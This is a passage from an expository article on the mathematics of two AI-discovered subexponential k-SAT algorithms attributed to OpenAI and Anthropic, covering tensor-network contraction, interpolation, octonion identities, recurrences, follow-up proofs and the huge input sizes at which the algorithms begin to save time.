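Dias and Lima give a short argument for why choosing the blends more cleverly cannot make every point require little computation. The construction can remove a variable from a clause at $T=t$ only if the variable's weight in its own blend is zero there, but that weight is 1 at $T=0$. The product of the weights for all occurrences is a polynomial with value 1 at $T=0$, and its degree is low enough for the interpolation to recover it exactly. If more than $q$ weights vanished at every point in $X$, the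 product and its first $q$ derivatives would all be zero at those points, and interpolation would return 0 at $T=0$ instead of 1. So at at least one point in $X$, the construction removes at most $q$ occurrences in this way and has to handle all the other links through the weighted sums or within the groups.

From this they derive a lower bound of $2^{\Omega(\sqrt n)}$ for this method on random 3-SAT formulas with more than three clauses per variable. The bound holds if the running time includes the enumeration the method actually performs. It is far below the proved running time, so there may be room for improvement, but it rules out a polynomial-time version. The argument does not apply to the recursive algorithm, which uses a different kind of interpolation.

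### A network instead of a formula

The interpolation algorithm counts each group by exhaustive search, so each group must be a smaller fraction of the formula as the formula grows. The algorithm in Appendix D always uses 64 groups and applies itself recursively to the pieces. This requires the pieces to be the same kind of object as the whole, and the pieces of a formula with blended variables are not.

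That object is a tensor network. In the definition of Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, every edge of a graph carries a bit, and every vertex $v$ has a table $T_v$ that gives a number for each combination of bits on the edges at $v$. For one setting of all the bits, multiply the numbers at all the vertices. The sum of these products over all settings is the contraction of the network:

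$$Z = \sum_{x\in\{0,1\}^E}\ \prod_{v} T_v(x|_{\delta(v)}),$$

where $E$ is the set of edges and $x|_{\delta(v)}$ is the list of bits on the edges at $v$.

The algorithm turns a formula into a network with one vertex for each clause, one for each variable, and an edge wherever a variable occurs in a clause. The table at a clause gives 1 if the bits satisfy the clause and 0 otherwise. The table at a variable gives 1 if all its bits are equal and 0 otherwise, so a variable cannot be true in one clause and false in another. The contraction equals the number of satisfying assignments.

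For $(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (x_2 \lor x_3)$, the network has four edges and 16 settings of the bits. The vertex for $x_2$ makes the product 0 in the eight settings where its two edges disagree. The other eight correspond to the assignments of the three variables, and five of them give a product of 1.

OpenAI's contraction theorem shows that a network with $O(\sigma)$ edges, and no more than about $\sigma^{9/10}$ at any vertex, can be contracted in time $2^{O(\sigma/\sqrt{\log\sigma})}$, up to factors polynomial in $\sigma$ and in the length of the network's description. The limit on edges per vertex keeps any single table to about $2^{\sigma^{9/10}}$ entries, far fewer than the total number of steps. A variable that occurs in too many clauses would break this limit, so the algorithm spreads it over a tree of equality vertices. The algorithm also puts an extra equality vertex in the middle of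 every edge, because the theorem requires a bipartite graph, meaning that the vertices split into two sets with edges only between the sets.

These changes make the network considerably larger than the formula. Dias and Lima count $12m-6n$ edges for a 3-SAT formula in which every variable occurs at least three times. At 4.26 clauses per variable, roughly the density at which random 3-SAT formulas switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable, this is about 45 edges per variable.

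### Where the square root comes from

At each level, the recursive algorithm again introduces a parameter and recovers the value at zero by Hermite interpolation, but it does all its arithmetic modulo a power of two. The number of derivatives it uses at an integer $t$ depends on the two-adic valuation of $t$, which is the number of times 2 divides $t$ (3 for $t = 40$, for example). The interpolation recovers the value at zero only modulo a power of two, and only for polynomials that satisfy certain integrality conditions, which is enough for the algorithm.

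The algorithm finds the derivatives by expanding the contraction around each point in auxiliary variables that OpenAI calls modes. The modes have weights 1, 2, 3 and so on. The algorithm assigns each mode a non-negative integer, multiplies it by the mode's weight, and adds up the products. Each combination of integers whose total is within a budget $p$ leads to a set of smaller contractions. The algorithm can ignore combinations that exceed the budget because it works modulo a power of two.

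The cost of a level depends on the number of combinations. With one mode of each weight, the combinations whose total is exactly $p$ correspond to the partitions of $p$, the ways of writing it as a sum of positive integers. There are five partitions of 4, namely $4$, $3+1$, $2+2$, $2+1+1$ and $1+1+1+1$. The number of partitions grows roughly as $e^{2\pi\sqrt{p/6}}$, which is exponential in $\sqrt p$ rather than in $p$. With $N$ modes of each weight, the estimate becomes

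$$e^{2\pi\sqrt{Np/6}}.$$

For a network with $M$ edges, Dias and Lima's account of the parameters gives $N = 6M/D$ and $p \approx 24MD/u$ at a given point. Here $D$ is a new quantity, unrelated to the earlier bound on weights, that halves each time the valuation goes up by one, and $u$ is the number of different valuations the interpolation uses. When we multiply $N$ by $p$, $D$ cancels and leaves $144M^2/u$. The number of combinations is therefore about

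$$2^{cM/\sqrt u}, \qquad c = \frac{2\pi\sqrt{24}}{\ln 2} \approx 44.4.$$

The saving comes from the factor $\sqrt u$. A larger $u$ lowers the budget at every point, because the interpolation is divided among more valuations. But an integer of size polynomial in $n$ is divisible by 2 at most $O(\log n)$ times, so $u$ cannot grow faster than $\log n$ unless the points become extremely large. At the top level, OpenAI takes $u = \lfloor \lceil\log_2 s\rceil/2^{17}\rfloor$, where $s = n+m$, which gives $2^{O(M/\sqrt{\log s})}$ combinations. With this choice, $u$ is zero whenever $\lceil\log_2 s\rceil < 2^{17}$. Szeider points out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is just exhaustive search on these inputs.

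### The recurrence

Each smaller contraction has at most $3/32$ of the edges of the network it came from. The number of valuations $u$ also falls from level to level. Dias and Lima find that the deeper levels add about 15% to the exponent of the top level, and their figures fit a recursion in which $u$ halves each time. Writing $E(M,u)$ for the logarithm of the running time, this gives

$$E(M,u) \le \frac{cM}{\sqrt u} + E\!\left(\frac{3M}{32},\frac u2\right) + O(\log s).$$

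For example, let $u = 10{,}000$, which requires $\log_2 s$ to be about 1.3 billion. The top level produces about $2^{0.444M}$ combinations, and each leads to networks with at most $0.094M$ edges. If the algorithm then summed over all the bits in those networks, the total exponent would be about $0.444M + 0.094M = 0.538M$, compared with $M$ for the original network. Going down one more level before summing reduces the exponent to about $0.444M + 0.059M + 0.009M = 0.512M$.

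Exhaustive search over the variables is faster than summing over all the edge bits, because a formula has far fewer variables than its network has edges. Beating exhaustive search therefore requires an even larger $u$.

Each level multiplies the main term by $(3/32)\sqrt2 \approx 0.133$, so the contributions form a geometric series:

$$\frac{cM_0}{\sqrt{u_0}}\,(1 + 0.133 + 0.018 + \cdots) \approx 1.153\,\frac{cM_0}{\sqrt{u_0}},$$

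where $M_0$ and $u_0$ are the values at the top. For clauses of fixed length, $M_0$ is $O(s)$. Since $u_0$ is proportional to $\log s$, the whole series is $O(s/\sqrt{\log s})$, and the top level accounts for almost 87% of it.

The recursion stops when a network has at most about $s/\sqrt{\log s}$ edges. The algorithm then sums over all the bits directly, which adds only another $s/\sqrt{\log s}$ to the exponent. The polynomial overhead at each level is negligible because there are few levels. The recursion becomes one level deeper only after the logarithm of the input size grows more than a hundredfold.

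The total running time is therefore $2^{O(s/\sqrt{\log s})}$. When $m$ is at most a constant times $n$, this is $2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, the stronger of OpenAI's two bounds.

### Formulas with many clauses

The $\log\log n$ factor in the general bound comes from formulas with more clauses. The algorithm can build the same network and run the same recursion as long as $m$ is at most about $n\log\log n$. The network then has $O(n\log\log n)$ edges, and the exponent becomes $O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})$.

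A formula above that density would produce too large a network. Ordinary sparsification helps, but to keep the number of formulas subexponential, it has to leave more than a constant number of clauses per variable, and the extra clauses cancel much of the reduction in the exponent. With ordinary sparsification, the interpolation algorithm's exponent is $n(\log\log n)^{k+1}/(\log n)^{1/(2k)}$, so for 3-SAT the denominator is the sixth root of $\log n$ instead of the square root.

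OpenAI's algorithm avoids most of this loss with parity checks, each of which tests whether an even number of clauses in a short list are false. A satisfying assignment passes every check because it makes no clause false. A single check can miss a violation, for example when two clauses in its list are false, so the lists have to overlap in a way that exposes such cases.

The lists come from error-correcting codes, which solve the same problem for corrupted data. A good code can detect up to $n$ errors among $\Delta n$ positions with on the order of $n\log\Delta$ checks. If $\Delta$ is a power of $\log n$, this is $O(n\log\log n)$, which is probably why the dense case has the same factor. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) traces the $\log\log n$ in Anthropic's bound to the logarithm of the clause density after sparsification.

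### Reading off the count

A formula on $n$ variables has at most $2^n$ satisfying assignments. The algorithm contracts the network modulo $2^{n+1}$, so the remainder it obtains is the exact count. The formula is satisfiable if the count is not zero. With a smaller modulus, a satisfiable formula could also give zero. For example, a formula with exactly eight satisfying assignments would give 0 modulo 8.

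The algorithm decides satisfiability without finding a satisfying assignment, since none of its intermediate numbers corresponds to a particular one. To find one, a user could set $x_1$ to true and count again, change it to false if the new count is zero, and repeat this for each remaining variable. This takes about $n$ more counts, and the running time remains subexponential.

Counting also allows cancellation, which testing for satisfiability does not. In *Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set*, Chen, Jiang and Zhu (2026) use cancellation to handle long clauses. For a formula with $h$ long clauses, they add a chain of bits $z_0,\dots,z_h$ and short clauses that force $z_{j-1}$ and $z_j$ to be equal whenever the $j$-th long clause is true. They set $z_0 = 0$, count once with $z_h = 0$ and once with $z_h = 1$, and subtract the second count from the first.

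If all the long clauses are true, every bit in the chain must equal $z_0$, so the assignment appears once in the first count and not at all in the second. If a long clause is false, its link in the chain imposes no constraint. Flipping every bit after that link pairs each possibility in the first count with one in the second, so they cancel. The first count minus the second is therefore the number of satisfying assignments. The method adds only $h-1$ variables, however long the clauses are.

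### Why the clause length has to be fixed

The algorithm can handle long clauses if there are few of them. Strassle and Subercaseaux show that the contraction theorem handles conditions on up to $n^{9/10}$ variables each in $2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ time, if the total length of the conditions is $O(n)$. Chen and colleagues' chain keeps the number of variables linear if the number of long clauses is linear.

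The algorithm has difficulty with formulas that have very many long clauses. Splitting each long clause into short ones adds new variables, so with $n^2$ long clauses even the chain would have about $n^2$ bits. Sparsification does not solve this, because the number of clauses it leaves grows rapidly with $k$. OpenAI's theorem therefore fixes $k$ first and lets the hidden constant depend on it. This is enough to refute SETH, which also concerns one fixed $k$ at a time, but it does not give an algorithm that is subexponential in $n$ for formulas with clauses of unlimited length.

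### Older ideas and the new step

Many of the algorithm's ingredients were decades old. Leslie Valiant's 1979 work on the permanent had shown how to count with polynomial identities, Craig Tovey had used cycles of copied variables in 1984, and sparsification came from the researchers who proposed ETH. Researchers had also used polynomials to beat exhaustive search. In 2017, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams, two of the three theorists now examining the proof, did so with three colleagues for systems of polynomial equations over the two-element field. Their algorithm runs in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ time, so it saves only a fixed fraction of the exponent.

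The new step was to deform a well-connected formula so that it nearly splits into separate parts at selected values of $T$, while keeping the degree low enough to recover the original count. Earlier methods relied on finding a good way to divide the original formula, and an expander has none. OpenAI's algorithm instead divides other members of the family produced by varying $T$, which need not be formulas. The recursion then improves the exponent using the same reduction from a hard sum to easier ones.

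Anthropic's algorithm also turns counting into the contraction of a tensor network and applies itself repeatedly to smaller or simpler networks. Majdoddin describes its central problem as a "clique sum", a network in which every vertex has an edge to every other and each edge carries a string of bits. The algorithm takes the tests that check whether the two ends of an edge agree and rewrites them as a sum of signed terms, rather than using interpolation to break the network apart. Each term takes little computation to contract in its own order. Both recursions gain a factor of about $\sqrt{\log n}$ in the exponent and lose a factor of $\log\log n$ on formulas with many clauses, so the two papers have the same bound.

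## Anthropic's algorithm and the shorter proofs that followed

Like OpenAI's recursive algorithm, Anthropic's algorithm starts from a tensor network, but it rewrites the network as a signed sum of simpler networks instead of using interpolation. Majdoddin's paper, which Claude models largely wrote under the author's direction, gives the fullest outside account of the construction.

### From clauses to a clique

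The algorithm gives every occurrence of a variable its own bit and adds a test that consecutive occurrences of the same variable agree. A variable that occurs $d$ times needs $d-1$ tests, so a formula with $m$ clauses of length $k$ and $n$ variables needs $km-n$ tests if every variable occurs. In $(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (x_2 \lor x_3)$, the only test links the two occurrences of $x_2$. Each clause becomes a node with a table that gives its number of solutions for each value of the shared bit. Both clauses have one solution when $x_2=0$ and two when $x_2=1$. Multiplying the tables entry by entry and adding over the shared bit gives $1\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 2 = 5$, the number of satisfying assignments.

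A 3-SAT formula with 4.26 clauses per variable has about 11.8 tests per variable, roughly a quarter of the number of edges in OpenAI's network.

In a large formula, the algorithm puts many clauses into each node and balances the nodes so that every pair shares about the same number of bits. This gives the clique sum, with $K$ nodes, a string of $\lambda$ bits on each of the $K(K-1)/2$ edges, and a table $W_a$ of integers at each node $a$:

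$$Z = \sum_{\text{all strings}}\ \prod_{a=1}^{K} W_a(\text{strings at } a).$$

Exhaustive search over $S = \lambda K(K-1)/2$ edge bits takes $2^S$ steps. A method that takes $2^{eS}$ steps has an exponent of $e$ per edge bit. Refuting ETH requires $e$ to fall towards zero as $K$ grows.

### Why the standard methods stall

One standard method merges nodes two at a time, in a fixed order, and sums over the bits that the merged nodes share. At some point a merged node contains between a third and two thirds of the original nodes. At least about $2K^2/9$ edges connect it to the rest, and its table needs an entry for every setting of the strings on those edges. The network has about $K^2/2$ edges, so this method cannot bring $e$ below $4/9$. Anthropic computes this limit in an appendix.

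Another method writes the whole sum as a combination of products, each with one linear expression per table. The smallest number of products needed is the tensor rank, and the fast algorithms for multiplying matrices are based on upper bounds on tensor rank. If a clique is split into two equal halves, about $K^2/4$ edges run between them, and the number of products must be at least the number of settings of the strings on those edges. The exponent per edge bit is therefore at least about $1/2$ for large $K$.

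Anthropic's algorithm combines the two methods. It expands the sum into many terms, but each term is still a network, and the algorithm can merge different nodes in different terms. Tensor rank is useful here mainly as a measure of what the older methods could achieve.

### What the octonions do

Suppose four nodes form a rectangle, with one diagonal edge joining the top left node to the bottom right and another joining the top right to the bottom left. If the algorithm merges each row into one node, both diagonals run between the two merged nodes, which then share $2\lambda$ bits for them. Merging each column instead also requires $2\lambda$ shared bits.

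Let $x$ and $y$ be the diagonal strings at the top left and top right, and $u$ and $v$ the strings at the bottom left and bottom right. The diagonals require $x=v$ and $y=u$. For strings of one bit, these two tests satisfy

$$2\,[x=v][y=u] = R + C,$$

$$R = [x\oplus y = u\oplus v]\,\sigma(x,y)\,\sigma(v,u), \qquad C = [x\oplus u = y\oplus v]\,\sigma(x,u)\,\sigma(v,y).$$

A bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, $\oplus$ is addition modulo 2, and $\sigma(p,q)$ is $-1$ if $p=q=1$ and $1$ otherwise. If both tests succeed, $R$ and $C$ are both 1. If exactly one fails, both are 0. If both fail, for example with $x=y=0$ and $u=v=1$, then $R=-1$ and $C=1$, so they cancel.

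$R$ connects the two rows through the single bit $x\oplus y$. One of its signs depends only on the top row and the other only on the bottom row. Merging the rows requires one shared bit instead of two, although merging the columns still requires two. With $C$, merging the columns requires one shared bit and merging the rows requires two.

The signs come from the complex numbers, where $i\cdot i=-1$. Similar identities exist for other number systems in which the length of a product is the product of the lengths. The quaternions have four basis elements, so their identity works for strings of two bits, and the octonions have eight, so theirs works for strings of three.

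For longer strings, the algorithm cuts the string into blocks and chooses $R$ or $C$ for each. There are too many combinations to treat separately, so Anthropic groups those with the same number of $C$ blocks. The merged nodes must then also share a label identifying the $C$ blocks, which takes up to one bit per block. If half the blocks use $C$, an octonion block takes $(3+6)/2+1 = 5.5$ bits on average, instead of 6. With quaternions the average is $(2+4)/2+1=4$ bits, the same as without the identity, and with complex numbers it rises from 2 bits to 2.5. By this count, the octonions are the first of these systems to save any bits. They are also the last, because Adolf Hurwitz proved in 1898 that no larger system has this property.

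Majdoddin checked whether the construction has any advantage before the recursion begins. It has none with three nodes, because there are no crossing diagonals. With four nodes and $N$ possible strings on each edge, every fixed merging order and every tensor-rank method needs at least $N^4$ steps. A single level of Anthropic's construction takes about $N^{3.83}$ if matrix multiplication is as fast as it could be, and about $N^{3.93}$ with the bounds in two recent preprints.

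### A better identity from partitions

Reducing 6 bits to 5.5 multiplies the exponent by $11/12$ at each level. Anthropic improves this factor in an appendix, using an identity based on integer partitions. Let $p(h)$ be the number of partitions of $h$, and let $h$ be the smallest integer with $p(h) \ge 2^\lambda$. The identity writes $h!\,[x=v][y=u]$ as a sum of $4h+1$ pieces, numbered from $-2h$ to $2h$.

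The middle piece needs roughly $\log_2 p(2h)$ shared bits, whether the algorithm merges rows or columns. The logarithm of $p(h)$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt h$, so doubling $h$ multiplies it by $\sqrt2$. The middle piece therefore costs about $1.41\lambda$ bits instead of $2\lambda$. Piece number $s$ costs about

$$\lambda\sqrt{2+s/h}\ \text{ for rows} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda\sqrt{2-s/h}\ \text{ for columns.}$$

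The sum of these two quantities is largest at $s=0$, so their average is at most $\sqrt2\,\lambda$, and the factor per level is $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.707$.

The strings have to be long for this to help much. For $\lambda = 10$ the formula gives $h=23$, and the middle piece still needs 19.3 bits, down from 20.

### Repeating the step

One level of the recursion starts with a clique of $g^2$ nodes arranged in a $g\times g$ grid. Each pair of rows and pair of columns defines a rectangle with two diagonals. For large $g$, almost all edges are diagonals of some rectangle (98% when $g=100$). The algorithm tries every way of choosing one piece for each rectangle. For each choice, it merges either each row or each column into a single node, whichever leaves fewer shared bits. The merged network has $g$ nodes and at most about 71% of the original bits. The algorithm then collects these nodes into far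 fewer balanced groups, each with at least $2^{18}$ nodes, and solves the resulting clique the same way.

Majdoddin sums up the recursion by saying that each level squares the number of nodes while the exponent per edge bit falls by a constant factor. The recursion that Majdoddin quotes from Anthropic's paper is slightly more complicated:

$$K_{\ell+1} = (s_\ell K_\ell)^2, \qquad e_{\ell+1} = \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt2} + 3\zeta_\ell\right)e_\ell + \frac{6}{K_\ell}.$$

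Here $s_\ell = 2^{3\ell+18}$ is the size of the groups, $\zeta_\ell = 2^{-\ell-5}$ allows for groups that do not balance perfectly, and the last term pays for the groups' own bits. Starting from exhaustive search on $2^{18}$ nodes gives these values:

| Level | $\log_2 K$ | Exponent per edge bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 1 |
| 1 | 72 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 186 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 420 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 894 | 0.32 |
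| 5 | 1,848 | 0.23 |

The summary is accurate in the limit but not for the first levels. The first step raises the number of nodes to its fourth power and reduces the exponent by only 20%. At the last step in the table, $\log_2 K$ is multiplied by 2.07 and the exponent by 0.713, close to the limits of 2 and 0.707.

After $\ell$ levels, $\log K$ is therefore proportional to about $2^\ell$ and $e$ to about $2^{-\ell/2}$, which makes $e$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{\log K}$. The construction chooses $K$ between $m^{1/90}$ and $m^{1/9}$, so $\log K$ is a fixed fraction of $\log m$, up to a factor of ten. The network has fewer than $km$ edge bits, and the running time is

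$$2^{O(km/\sqrt{\log m})}.$$

Better pieces could improve the square root. If a piece required $2\lambda$ bits in one direction and none in the other, each level would halve the exponent, and $e$ would be proportional to $1/\log K$, but no one knows whether pieces this good exist. Majdoddin proves that no algorithm built on such grids can do better than $1/\log_2 K$.

### Formulas with many clauses

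To get a bound in terms of $n$, Anthropic first sparsifies the formula so that each variable occurs in at most $\Delta$ clauses. The nodes now hold variables instead of clauses, and the algorithm checks for violated clauses by inclusion–exclusion. For a given assignment, it adds 1 for every even-sized set of violated clauses, including the empty set, and subtracts 1 for every odd-sized set. The total is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. With two violated clauses, for example, the total is $1-2+1=0$.

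Running through all sets of clauses would take too long, so the algorithm considers only sets of up to about $n/\log\Delta$ clauses. The total can then be wrong for assignments that violate more clauses than that, so Anthropic uses parity checks to remove them. It takes the checks from a family in which at least a quarter of the members detect any given large set of violated clauses. At each step, some check in the family must catch at least a quarter of the bad assignments that remain. There are at most $2^n$ bad assignments, so about $2.4n$ well-chosen checks catch them all. The final bound on the running time is $2^{O(k^2 n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$.

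### How similar the two proofs are

*ETH Is Dead* (Hermes, 2026) gives the length of OpenAI's paper as 67 pages. Anthropic's paper has at least seven appendices and 92 references. The table compares the two papers, using OpenAI's recursive algorithm.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Input | k-SAT, any fixed $k$ | k-SAT, any fixed $k$ |
| Central object | Tensor network that varies with a parameter | Clique sum |
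| Main step | Recovers the count from other parameter values | Rewrites crossing edges as a signed sum |
| Exponent for $O(n)$ clauses | $O(n/\sqrt{\log n})$ | $O(n/\sqrt{\log n})$ |
| Exponent in general | $O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})$ | $O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})$ |
| Length | 67 pages | At least seven appendices |
| Earlier results used | Hermite interpolation, error-correcting codes, sparsification | Eight-square identity of the octonions, growth of partition numbers, sparsification |

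Besides having bounds in common, both proofs count with tensor networks, use parity checks on formulas with many clauses, and get the square root from partition numbers. These numbers count the combinations of modes in OpenAI's proof, and in Anthropic's they determine how many bits a piece needs. The similarities may point to a common underlying structure.

The two proofs are still different. OpenAI's algorithm makes most of its saving at the top level, whereas Anthropic's saves a little at each level and needs another level every time $\log n$ roughly doubles. OpenAI's proof also has no counterpart to the identity for crossing diagonals.

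*Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT* (Goenka and Jhanwar, 2026) uses both companies' algorithms in interactive proofs, where a powerful computer convinces a weaker one that a formula has a certain number of satisfying assignments. The powerful computer has to calculate sums in which a clause can have any integer weight, not just 0 or 1, and both algorithms can do this. Anthropic's recursion gives the exponent $O(n/\sqrt{\log n})$ on formulas with $O(n)$ clauses. OpenAI's interpolation algorithm gives an exponent larger by a factor of $(\log\log n)^2$, but Goenka and Jhanwar can show that it needs only polynomial memory. OpenAI's paper also has a faster, recursive algorithm that they did not use, so the comparison makes OpenAI's result look slower than it is.

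The differences in method are consistent with Anthropic's statement that the discoveries were independent. A proof derived from the other company's text would probably have kept its central construction. The shared ingredients are only weak evidence against independence, because sparsification, parity checks and partition numbers are standard material that both models would have learned in training. The mathematics does not explain why both models succeeded on the same day.

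### Shorter proofs

A refutation of ETH can be much simpler than the proof in either paper, because any subexponential bound is enough. It also only has to handle formulas with a linear number of clauses, by the sparsification lemma. Anthropic's recursion would work with the octonions alone. The factor of $11/12$ per level would divide the exponent by about $(\log n)^{0.126}$ instead of $\sqrt{\log n}$, which still refutes the hypothesis. The proof would then not need the partition identity or the parity checks.

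The early follow-up proofs by Shiva Kintali and Ryan O'Donnell make this kind of trade, as Computational Complexity noted with approval.

Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed in November with an 18-page paper. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes its opening sentence, which describes an "alternative elementary and self-contained proof". "Elementary" means that the proof avoids advanced theory, though it can still be difficult. "Self-contained" means that readers don't need to read either company's paper first. Goenka and Jhanwar describe Mazor and Pass's method as "geographic information retrieval" and leave a comparison with the other proofs for a later version of their paper. The phrase normally refers to searching for documents by location, and its connection with counting assignments is not obvious.

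Mazor and Pass also had help from AI, and state at the end of their paper that they used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and try out possible constructions. They also used it to formalize proof sketches and to help with the writing. They call ChatGPT "invaluable in exploring definitions and proof approaches" but credit themselves with the main ideas. At Anthropic, by contrast, the model found the core algorithm.

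## The input size at which the algorithms begin to save time

Neither company's algorithm saves time on any formula that a computer could store. A $2^{o(n)}$ bound guarantees a saving only above some input size, which can be arbitrarily large. An algorithm that used exhaustive search on every formula with up to $10^{100}$ variables and a subexponential method on larger ones would still refute ETH.

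The crossover point is the input size beyond which an algorithm's proved bound is lower than an older method's. The older method can be exhaustive search over $2^n$ assignments or the best algorithm known before October 2026, which makes the crossover point larger. Majdoddin's baselines for 3-SAT are two earlier counting algorithms, one that takes about $2^{0.711n}$ steps and another that takes about $2^{0.528m}$ and is faster when there are few clauses. For formulas with any number of clauses, Majdoddin's baseline is a deterministic algorithm that only decides satisfiability, in about $2^{0.409n}$ steps.

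### The effect of the hidden constant

OpenAI's theorem does not specify the constant in its exponent. With $O(n)$ clauses, the exponent is at most $Cn/\sqrt{\ln n}$ for some $C$. This is less than $n$, the exponent for exhaustive search, when $\ln n > C^2$, so the crossover is at $n = e^{C^2}$. Doubling $C$ raises the crossover to its fourth power. The crossover is about 55 variables for $C = 2$, $10^{43}$ for $C = 10$, and $10^{1086}$ for $C = 50$.

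The general bound has an extra factor of $\log\log n$ and is even more sensitive to the constant $C$. Dias and Lima calculate that it beats exhaustive search from about $10^{32}$ variables if $C = 2$, $10^{126}$ if $C = 3$ and $10^{3517}$ if $C = 10$. Finding the real crossover requires working out the constant from the proof.

### OpenAI's two algorithms

Szeider did part of this calculation on October 27, the day after the announcement, by finding the input size at which each of OpenAI's algorithms stops being exhaustive search. In the recursive algorithm of Appendix D, the number of valuations $u$ is $\lceil\log_2(n+m)\rceil/2^{17}$ rounded down, so it stays at zero until $n+m$, the total number of variables and clauses, exceeds $2^{131071}$. The algorithm is exhaustive search up to that size.

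The interpolation algorithm in the main text tests whether its parameters are usable and searches exhaustively if they are not. Szeider finds that it searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than about $2^{10^{10}}$ variables, and provides a script that reproduces both thresholds in exact integer arithmetic.

A recursion that has started does not yet save time. Dias and Lima show that once the recursive algorithm is active, the running time its proof guarantees is at least

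$$2^{K_0 M/\sqrt{\log_2(n+m)}}, \qquad K_0 \approx 16{,}077,$$

where $M$ is the number of edges in the network. Since $M$ is at least $2n$ when every variable occurs, the exponent is at least $32{,}154\,n/\sqrt{\log_2(n+m)}$. At an input size of $2^{131072}$ the square root is 362, which makes the guarantee no better than $2^{88n}$. It can fall below $2^n$ only when the square root exceeds 32,154, at input sizes above $2^{1.03 \times 10^9}$. Random formulas with 4.26 clauses per variable have larger networks, and for them the crossover is above $2^{5.3 \times 10^{11}}$ variables. In the notation used above, $C$ is about 600,000.

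A loose estimate in the proof could make these figures too pessimistic. Dias and Lima tested this by counting exactly how many combinations of modes the algorithm must go through in three small cases. The logarithm of the exact number was 87% to 90% of the logarithm of the estimate, and they expect the two to converge, so the looseness of the estimate explains little of why the figures are so high. They could not calculate a constant for formulas with many clauses, because OpenAI's proof doesn't specify one of the quantities that the constant depends on.

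The proof also requires $u$ to be at least $(\log_2(n+m))^{4/5}$, which at the top level holds only for inputs larger than $2^{2^{85}}$. Read literally, this condition moves the crossover to much larger inputs. Majdoddin sets it aside because the proof uses it only to absorb some small factors, and a $u$ of a few hundred is enough for that. With the condition set aside, the crossover with the best earlier algorithms is about $2^{4.4 \times 10^{10}}$ clauses for formulas with one clause per variable, and about $2^{1.4 \times 10^{12}}$ at 4.26 clauses per variable.

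Much of the constant comes from the choice of $2^{17}$ as the divisor. Making every improvement that Majdoddin could justify but did not prove would reduce the constant per network edge from 18,535 (which includes the deeper levels) to between 106 and 134. For one clause per variable, the input size at which the algorithms begin to save time would still be at least $2^{370{,}000}$.

### Anthropic's algorithm

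Anthropic announces its result as a $2^{o(n)}$ bound without giving an input size, and Majdoddin notes that both companies say their algorithms are not meant to be run. The one crossover in Anthropic's paper is for formulas with as many clauses as variables, where its bound beats exhaustive search only when the number of clauses, $m$, exceeds about $10^{2408}$ ($\log m > 8{,}000$).

The crossover at $2^{8046}$ clauses can be derived from the recursion. The network has fewer than $3m$ edge bits, so an exponent of $e$ per edge bit gives a running time of about $2^{3em}$. When $m = n$, this is less than $2^n$ if $e$ is below 1/3. The recursion first reaches such an exponent at its fourth level, where $e \approx 0.32$ and the network has $K = 2^{894}$ nodes. The construction requires $m \ge K^9$, so $m$ must be at least $2^{9 \times 894} = 2^{8046}$.

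To beat the best earlier counting algorithm on the same formulas, $e$ must fall below $0.528/3 \approx 0.176$. That takes two more levels and moves the crossover to $2^{33858}$. At 4.26 clauses per variable, it takes ten levels in all, and the crossover is $2^{552042}$. Each extra level slightly more than doubles the logarithm of the required size, so a modest improvement in the older method can square the crossover.

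Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, writes that the algorithm becomes faster than exhaustive search at $10^{10000}$ variables and attributes this figure to Anthropic's analysis. The figure is about $2^{33219}$, far above the one in Anthropic's paper. It may come from the version of the algorithm in Anthropic's Lean files. According to Majdoddin, an October 29 note by Tulsyan gives $2^{33858}$ clauses, or about $10^{10192}$, as the point where that version becomes faster than exhaustive search.

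These figures are for formulas with few clauses per variable. For general 3-SAT, the parity checks take up most of the network. The paper's inequalities give about 8,000 edge bits per variable, compared with two for a formula with one clause per variable. The exponent per edge bit therefore has to be thousands of times smaller, and the crossover rises to $2^{2.2 \times 10^{12}}$ variables.

### Lowering the crossover

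Majdoddin lowers the crossover for one clause per variable from $2^{33858}$ to $2^{417}$ without changing the basic recursion. Using the smallest groups of nodes that the proof allows lowers it to $2^{28761}$, and starting from $2^7$ nodes instead of $2^{18}$ lowers it to $2^{22264}$. The largest gain comes from the smallest networks, which Anthropic's algorithm solves by exhaustive search. Merging their nodes with fast matrix multiplication instead roughly halves the starting exponent, which saves two levels and lowers the crossover to $2^{5396}$.

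The other two changes concern the step from the formula to the network. Anthropic bounds the number of edge bits by $3m$, but the exact number is $3m - n$, which is a third smaller when $m = n$. Using the exact number lowers the crossover to $2^{1538}$. Majdoddin then proves that the clauses can be divided among the nodes so evenly that $m$ needs to be only about $K^{2.4}$ instead of $K^9$, which lowers the crossover further to $2^{417}$. At 4.26 clauses per variable, the same changes lower the crossover from $2^{552042}$ to $2^{10766}$.

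Majdoddin proves each of these changes but computes the crossovers using only the main term of the bound. The omitted terms can only add to the running time, so the true crossovers are higher, though probably not by much at these sizes. The figures for general 3-SAT are less certain. A sharper count and the better starting point reduce its crossover to an estimated $2^{8.6 \times 10^9}$ variables.

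### Limits of the two methods

Better constants cannot make Anthropic's method practical. Majdoddin's lower bound of $1/\log_2 K$ on the exponent per edge bit applies to every algorithm built on the same kind of grid. General 3-SAT needs about 1,270 edge bits per variable by the sharper count, so beating the $2^{0.409n}$ algorithm requires an exponent per edge bit below $0.409/1270 \approx 0.00032$, which means $\log_2 K$ must exceed about 3,100. Since the construction needs at least $K^2$ variables, no algorithm of this kind beats the $2^{0.409n}$ algorithm on general 3-SAT with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables.

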